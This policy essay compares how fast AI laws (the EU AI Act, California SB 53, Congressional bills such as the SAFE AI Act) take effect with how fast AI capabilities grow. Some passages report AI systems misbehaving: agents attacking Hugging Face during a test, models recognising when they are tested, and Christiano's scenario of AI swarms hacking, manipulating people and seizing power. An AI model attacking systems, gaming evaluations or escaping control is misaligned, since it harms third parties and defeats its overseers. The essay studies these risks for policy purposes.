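In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by purpose. Software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and face requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight, while a spam filter would face almost none. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU scrambled to change the Act once generative models became prominent.

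| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments add general-purpose AI to their version | 19 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for developers of the underlying models | 26 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a common text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
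| August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models 44 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made those models a political issue. More than half of that time came after the negotiators had agreed on the text.

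Late technical standards held up the high-risk duties. The Act requires a company to make its hiring software accurate and robust but leaves the details to European standards bodies, whose members include companies and national experts. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission asked these bodies for standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, partly because companies could not yet know how to comply. The National Law Review reported that the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force eight months later, on July 27, 2026, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have begun.

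Developers of general-purpose models got their guidance sooner, through a code of practice that independent experts drafted in about nine months. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU saved time by having experts write a code that companies could decline, so nobody had a reason to block it.

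### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed laws on frontier developers faster than the EU did, though the state laws require less. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. Legislators introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53.

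The second law, SB 53, was easier to agree on because it was milder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that several states responded to the dispute over SB 1047 with bills that focused more on transparency and less on liability. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not let the state block a model.

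New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit, but that requirement doesn't start until 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules.

More states may follow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the November elections. They think states may move faster than Congress, where a Democratic majority will face a Republican president.

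### The bills in Congress

Congress can pass an AI law quickly when hardly anyone opposes it. In June 2024, senators introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Platforms had another year to set up a system for removing the images, so the whole process took 23 months. The law protects people who never bought an AI product, so legislation can sometimes correct the market's failure to protect outsiders.

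Congress had passed nothing on frontier models by early December 2026. Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023) describes a December 2023 bill that would have made developers disclose more about their models. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) shows that a bill with the same name was back at the introduction stage in March 2026. Senator John Hickenlooper told WFTV (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*) that Congress had made too little progress in the three years since Senate Democrats formed a working group on the subject.

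Drafting sped up in the summer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft on June 4 and introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a Senate bill might appear the following week. By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

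By December, there were four bills that would have given the government power to stop a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three in the table, and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers the fourth.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies, set binding safety standards, let the commerce secretary block a release | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
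| MONITOR Act | Require government approval before a release, with testing by independent organisations | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require independent evaluation and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Introduced on July 23; Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's formal support |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down, let the Department of Homeland Security order them to | In a House committee since July 23 |

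The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to keep meaningful oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would include civil penalties and allow states to adopt stronger protections.

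Most of the bill's duties would begin 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed it on June 30, 2027, those duties would begin at the end of 2028, about 29 months after AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. This sequence is sensible because the government needs few staff to issue a single order but has to recruit evaluators and write standards before it can test every model.

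The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security only 90 days to write its rules, while OSHA's fastest significant standard took 15 months. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill may not cover that attack. It counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran could fix this with an amendment, but the gap shows how easily a quickly drafted bill can leave out cases it is meant to cover.

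Much of the disagreement is about whether federal law should override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the override made it worse than nothing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own obligations in several areas. In November, Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal law does.

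Obernolte still hoped to get the summer bill through the House before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill not passed by then expires, and its sponsors must start again.

The new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to support it. Trump may then refuse to sign it. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) interpreted his remark that existing powers were adequate as a sign that he would. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour. Some Republicans want a law on catastrophic risk, including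 Ted Cruz, who has led the Senate's negotiations. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Faster lawmaking is not always better. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

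A hospital that has tried an AI model for a month can stop using it the next day, but after ten years it may have reorganised its records around the model and retired the staff who knew how to work without it. AI can also become entrenched politically. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump resists anything that could hinder the AI industry, partly because he sees it as an engine of the American stock market. It becomes harder for any government to restrain AI companies as more of the country's savings depend on them.

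Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be mistaken, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. His advice works for errors that people notice in time, but it helps less with a catastrophe.

Critics of early regulation worry that a legislature will lock its mistakes into law. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every steam vehicle on the road with a red flag. Parliament freed light vehicles from such rules only in 1896. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

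The AI Act's history partly supports the critics. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 proposal within a year, the law would not have mentioned the models that mattered most by 2023, and the EU would have needed to start amending it at once. The delay gave Parliament time to see ChatGPT. But an early law could have given the EU a regulator with trained staff, and adding a chapter to an existing law may be quicker than passing a first law.

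Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, questions whether law simply lags behind technology at all. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separates four problems that people tend to lump together:

- A new technology may create a need for a new rule.
- It may be unclear how an old rule applies.
- An old rule may cover too much or too little.
- An old rule may have lost its purpose.

Fraud is illegal whether a person or a model writes the deceptive email, so it needs no new law. It is less clear whether software counts as a product in a damages suit, but a court can settle that without waiting for a legislature. A law can also cover too little, as the 2021 version of the AI Act did. Bennett Moses has also argued that "technology" is a poor thing to regulate, and that lawmakers should start from the harm they want to prevent.

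Her criticism is a good reason not to measure the response lag by counting the years until a government passes a law called an AI act. It is less reassuring about frontier models, because no general American law required developers to test a model for catastrophic risks before releasing it. This is therefore mostly a problem of the first kind, where old law helps least.

### When governments acted fast

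The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. By the time another large company, WorldCom, admitted to false accounts in late June 2002, the House had passed a bill to tighten the rules on company accounts and auditors, and a Senate committee had approved another. The Senate then passed its bill 97 to 0, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30. Congress needed just five weeks after WorldCom's admission because it had done the drafting after Enron's collapse, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission already existed to enforce the law.

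Acting quickly had drawbacks. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress had adopted ready-made remedies, although research gave little reason to expect them to work. Small companies complained about the cost of auditing their internal controls. Regulators postponed the audit requirement for them several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them.

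The FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash because it already had the power to ground aircraft, though it had not used that power after the first crash. Congress did not change how the FAA certifies new aircraft until December 2020, 21 months after the second crash.

The authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines is the best example of a regulator preparing in advance. A 2004 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a medicine in an emergency before it has all the evidence needed for full approval. During 2020 the agency told companies what it expected, including that a vaccine prevent at least half of cases. Pfizer and BioNTech ran a trial with about 44,000 people and applied on November 20, and the FDA authorised their vaccine three weeks later. The FDA could decide quickly because everyone agreed on what to measure. Nobody can yet run a comparable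 trial to show that an AI model will not escape its developer's control.

China regulated generative AI within nine months of ChatGPT's release. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in April 2023, and final rules took effect on August 15. The agency could issue them under existing data and cybersecurity laws, without a vote in the legislature. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has described how Chinese regulators also reused tools from their earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, such as a register where companies must file information about their algorithms. The final rules were softer than the draft, which had required everything a model produced to be true. A democracy would struggle to copy China's method in full, since companies there have little chance to challenge a regulator in court and the rules also serve political censorship,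 but any government could reuse an existing register and law.

In each of these cases, officials had a regulator, a legal power or a nearly finished bill before they needed it. American AI policy has some of this. CAISI already tests models, and the Center for American Progress describes how the Trump administration has held back releases without a statute, by asking companies to wait. Such requests depend on who is president and whether the company agrees, so Schiff and others want to put the power into law.

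### Laws that can change faster

A legislature can shorten the next response by *delegating*, or letting an agency fill in or update the details of a law. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. California delegated less in SB 53, under which a state department recommends updates to the law's definitions each year but only the legislature can adopt them.

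OSHA makes rules slowly despite its delegated powers, because those powers came with heavy procedures. Courts can also limit an agency's emergency powers. In November 2021 OSHA ordered large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested, and the Supreme Court blocked the order ten weeks later, finding that Congress had not given the agency so broad a power. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. A bill to let CAISI limit the growth of AI capabilities would therefore have to grant that power explicitly, as the SAFE AI Act does.

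The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, warns that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to test them. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be quicker and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Vedomosti reports that Obernolte's bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

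A slow regulator can delay a harmless model as easily as a dangerous one. The American AI Security Act limits this delay by giving the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. This protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through.

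With *capability thresholds*, legislators do not need to predict when a danger will arrive. A law might require certain safeguards for any model able to help a beginner make a pathogen. The duty would begin when a model reached that threshold, whether in one year or ten, without another vote in Congress. Legislators could agree on the safeguards while the danger was still hypothetical and no company had a finished product to defend.

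Capability is hard to measure, especially in models that can recognise a test, so lawmakers often use substitutes that are easier to count. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the most capable system on the market could fall outside the law during its first months, when people know least about it. A better rule would start from tests of capability and use cost only to decide which models to test.

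Legislatures can also give a law an expiry date, which forces them to look at it again. This addresses the worry about locking in mistakes, but it assumes that the legislature will be able to act when the date comes. In July 2023 a federal programme to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because Congress did not renew it. The House had voted 409 to 1 for renewal, but a single senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

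The effect of a deadlock in Congress depends on which part of the law expires. If safety duties expire, developers are free of them until Congress agrees again. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan instead put a three-year limit on its override of state laws. If Congress had passed that draft and then done nothing, the states would have regained their powers after three years.

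## Comparing the speed of AI progress, adoption and regulation

Eighteen months is quick for a legislature. California took 23 months to go from its first bill on frontier models to a law in force, and the SAFE AI Act would give companies 18 months just to prepare. How much AI changes in the meantime determines whether such a slow correction comes too late.

Let *L* be the response lag and *D* the *doubling time*, the time in which a growing measure of AI capability doubles. By the time the correction takes effect, the measure has grown by a factor of

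2^(*L*/*D*)

For example, if capability doubles every 6 months, it doubles three times during an 18-month lag and ends up eight times as high.

The best-known doubling times come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR found that the horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. Later estimates fall in between. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives 4 to 4.5, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly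 4. These estimates rely largely on METR's measurements, so they are not independent.

Over an 18-month lag, the horizon grows about 6-fold if it doubles every 7 months, 23-fold if it doubles every 4 months, and 71-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Seven months is only 2.4 times as long as 89 days, but the shorter doubling time produces about 12 times as much growth.

Longer lags make the choice of *D* matter even more. The European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Over 44 months, capability would grow by a factor of 78 at a 7-month doubling time and about 2,000 at a 4-month doubling time, though the latter figure is not a forecast. The choice hardly matters for a company repairing its own product. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, in which capability would grow by only about 2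 percent even at a 4-month doubling time.

### What a time horizon measures

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would need. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results to find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in a year, doubling every 3.3 months.

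A 12-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. No hospital would accept that failure rate. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter standard and report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour by early 2026, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Those figures imply a doubling time of less than eight months, but the tasks are far shorter than 12 hours.

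METR's tasks also have clear instructions and easily scored results, unlike much of what people do at work. The horizon doesn't measure danger either. Suppose an expert would need 40 hours to break into a certain power company. A model with a 10-hour horizon will usually fail, but a model with a 40-hour horizon, two doublings later, will succeed about half the time. Two doublings take 8 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, or 14 months if it doubles every 7. The company's risk rises sharply in that time, after years in which better models made little difference to it.

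METR's longest time-horizon estimates are its least reliable. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the model's limit, so the result depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR had already corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust. The time horizon therefore can't show whether the 89-day trend continued through 2026.

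### Other measures over the same 18 months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index that leaves room for newer models to score higher. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year. At these rates, an 18-month lag amounts to 21 to 22.5 points, more than the 17-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The leading developers remain close together. Zvi's *AI #195*, a newsletter from November 2026, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

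A steady gain of 14 points a year on the index can describe the same progress as repeated doubling of METR's horizon. The index resembles the decibel scale, on which each equal step multiplies the power of the sound by the same amount. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and METR's horizon grew 61-fold, which is about one doubling for every 4 points. If that ratio held, a gain of 14 or 15 points a year would double the horizon roughly every three and a half months. Two models are thin evidence for a ratio, but the index still gives little reason to think AI is improving more slowly than METR's figures suggest.

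Adoption is slower. According to Census Bureau data, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. Another 18 months at that pace would bring it to 31 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, discussed the data in August 2026.

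| Measure | Pace | Change in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, METR's estimate for 2019–2025 | Doubles every 7 months | About 6 times |
| Time horizon, Anthropic's estimate | Doubles every 4 months | About 23 times |
| Time horizon, METR's estimate since 2024 | Doubles every 89 days | About 71 times |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 14 to 15 points a year | 21 to 22.5 points |
| American firms using AI | 4 percentage points in 8 months | 9 percentage points |

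A regulator that needs 18 months is far too slow for the pace in the third row but perhaps fast enough for the pace in the last. Much of the dispute about whether institutions can keep up is over which row's pace they have to match.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for watching how quickly people adopt AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

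They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Take a hospital that wants earlier warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

1. *Invention* is a new method, such as the language model.
2. *Innovation* is a product made with it, such as a program that reads patients' records and warns of sepsis.
3. *Adoption* is the hospital's decision to use the program.
4. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of such programs, which may require new procedures, training and laws.

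Test scores measure progress in invention, and each later stage has its own limits on speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, but the process took more than two decades because every round put people at risk.

Adoption is slow where mistakes are serious. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a sepsis warning program that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The program used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so in testing it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.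 Most used simple, decades-old methods.

Electricity shows how long diffusion can take. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how people worked.

Bengio and colleagues write that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading AI systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such counts don't measure how much each person uses AI. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The same objection applies to the Census figures, which count a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that lets AI run its accounts.

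Narayanan and Kapoor derive their view of risk from the four stages. If AI does harm when people use it, regulators can act at that point, and a better model in a laboratory doesn't by itself give them less time. Organisations will also want a system to do well at minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

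They want most defences against misuse placed outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, but a spam filter can look for signs of fraud. More generally, they recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from a shock and recover from it. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, because there may be no other defence once a model leaks. They admit that if they are wrong about superintelligent AI, some of their own proposals, such as encouraging openly available models, would make it harder to control.

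Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, but they want regulation to fill the gaps, along with compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that slow regulation is a problem even if adoption never speeds up. They also say that rapid adoption in tasks where errors have serious consequences would be evidence against their view. Their analysis excludes military AI.

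In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing quickly. They concluded that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. Their position is consistent, but it means only data on use can test the economic half of their view. The Census figures support that half so far. Narayanan repeated the forecast in 2026, when he told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the effects would take decades.

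### Harms that need no wide adoption

The main objection to their view is that some of the worst harms do not depend on how many firms use AI, because one criminal group with one capable model may be able to cause them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can misuse AI to cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

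They have some reason to expect it to help defenders. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems being tested. To make a biological weapon, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

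But organisations also have to adopt defences. A software company may find and fix a flaw in a day, while a hospital with two technicians takes months to install the fix. If organisations are as slow to change as Narayanan and Kapoor say, their slowness protects the public from badly tested medical software but also leaves the public exposed to attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as being at real risk, and they don't claim the transition will be smooth. They also call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, which they blame on the American government's difficulty in getting ordinary things done.

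Accidents during training and testing are harder to fit into the four stages. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their 2025 guide that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They could defend this principle by arguing that connecting agents to tools and a network is a kind of deployment, but a regulator who monitors products on the market would still have missed the attack.

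They responded in September 2026 with the essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. They also write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that controlling more capable agents will require enough investment in research, usable tools and changes inside companies. They want developers to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how companies govern themselves as an important way to "pace the frontier". They remain cautiously optimistic, but are less confident than in 2025, when they wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it did not seem particularly hard.

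The third case, developers' use of AI to build AI, matters most for the speed comparison because it could shorten *D* itself. Developers can adopt AI very quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Over roughly the same months, the share of American firms using AI at all rose by a few percentage points.

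In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he expects AI to speed up its own development, which could soon lead to billions of agents that outdo the best humans at almost everything. He thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two.

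Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no improvement in a model's design can remove obstacles outside the laboratory. A new drug still needs trials on people, and a bank still has to agree to hand over its accounts. This argument is strong when applied to economic growth but weaker against Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems hack computers and manipulate people, because these obstacles mostly slow down actors who need other people's consent.

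Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is close to automating research, the subject of an August 2026 article they list in *At a glance*. The article is based on two case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had written the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle the question, and an agent that does only the engineering still speeds up the researchers it works for.

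If research did speed up, the formula with a constant *D* would understate the problem. In Gan's model of three racing developers, AI makes the first half of its progress in about 15 months of the 18-month period and the second half in the last 3. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months. These figures are assumed rather than measured, but they show how a government could see what looked like manageable progress for more than a year and then have three months left to act.

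The table sorts the main kinds of harm by what sets their pace.

| Harm | What sets the pace | Would a correction after 18 months be in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions in hospitals, banks and hiring | Adoption by organisations | Often, because use spreads over years |
| Unhealthy dependence on chatbots | Adoption by consumers | Too late for many early users |
| Cyberattacks and weapons made with AI's help | The best model an attacker can get, and the speed of repairs | Only if defences are already in place |
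| Attacks or escapes during training and testing | The capability of unreleased models | Probably not |
| Loss of control as AI builds AI | The speed of research inside developers | Perhaps not before the process is over |

This difference in pace makes the European Union's revised timetable look better. The EU postponed the duties for software used in hiring, where change is slow, but did not postpone enforcement of the duties on developers of general-purpose models, where change is fast.

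### How fast to adopt when harms appear through use

Governments can also influence how quickly people adopt AI. Economists have studied how fast adoption should be when nobody yet knows how harmful a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) concludes that adoption should start slowly and speed up as experience reassures people. It also finds that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity. However, *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that faster adoption can be better.

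The two papers differ mainly on how people learn about the technology's dangers. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many firms use the technology, so they can learn by waiting. Gans considers learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology.

In a hypothetical example, a new technology would bring $10 billion in benefits a year if everyone used it. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful and would do $100 billion of permanent damage in its first year, before the government banned it. The benefits and the damage both shrink in proportion if fewer people use it. Once people know it is safe, they can use it fully for ten more years and gain $100 billion.

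| First year | Expected total if time reveals the truth | Expected total if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $80 billion | Nothing yet, and the same doubt remains |
| A tenth of people use it | $79 billion | $79 billion |
| Everyone uses it | $70 billion | $70 billion |

If people can find out whether there is harm simply by waiting, waiting is best. If they can find out only through use, waiting a year just delays the benefits, and it is much better to run a trial with a tenth of the population, which the example assumes is large enough to reveal the harm. The best choice also depends on how easily people can undo the harm. If the damage at full use were only $10 billion because people could quickly switch back, everyone should start at once, for an expected gain of $88 billion. Gans also finds that reversibility strengthens the case for speed.

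A hospital has to use its sepsis program to find out that it gives false alarms, but researchers can find out in a laboratory that a model recognises when it is being tested. The advice to learn through use therefore best suits the first row of the table of harms, provided that someone records the failures and can reverse the decision.

It suits the last rows badly, because there a smaller trial does not mean less damage. If a single test could cause the whole disaster, and the disaster cost $1,000 billion, the small trial in the example would lose $119 billion on average. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for proof an "evidence dilemma", which is close to Collingridge's dilemma. For dangers of this kind, resolving it requires evidence that can be gathered without running the risk, such as from tests on weaker models or in sealed environments.

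### Closing the gap from either side

Growth during the lag depends only on *L*/*D*, the lag divided by the doubling time, so a government can reduce that growth by acting faster or by slowing the technology down. At a 4-month doubling time, an 18-month lag allows 23-fold growth. Cutting the lag to 9 months or stretching the doubling time to 8 months reduces that to about 5-fold, and doing both reduces it to about 2-fold.

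Shortening the lag doesn't slow useful progress, but a government in a hurry may write a bad rule. Agreeing on capability thresholds beforehand can reduce that risk, and it brings *L* close to zero for dangers that somebody foresaw. A longer doubling time also helps with unforeseen dangers, because it gives every court, regulator and safety researcher more time, but it delays whatever good the technology would do.

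Lengthening *D* substantially takes more than a modest cut in research. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the 18-month period only to about 22 months. The effect is small because total computing power keeps growing and research has diminishing returns. The common rule that would stretch the period to 69 months requires an almost complete halt to capability research. A correction that took 18 months from the start of the period would arrive at the end of the 18-month period, but about a quarter of the way through the 69-month one.

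Gan also finds that developers would slow down on their own if each published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead by racing. But Gan cautions that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour openness, but their reasons are competition and defence.

Limiting access to a finished model leaves *D* unchanged but makes attackers wait longer for the capability. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can't delay attackers longer than that. A three-month delay, for example, would protect software companies that need two months to repair the flaws a new model can find, but a hospital that needs a year to install the repairs would still be exposed for nine months.

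## What companies and governments did after the AI agent incidents of 2026

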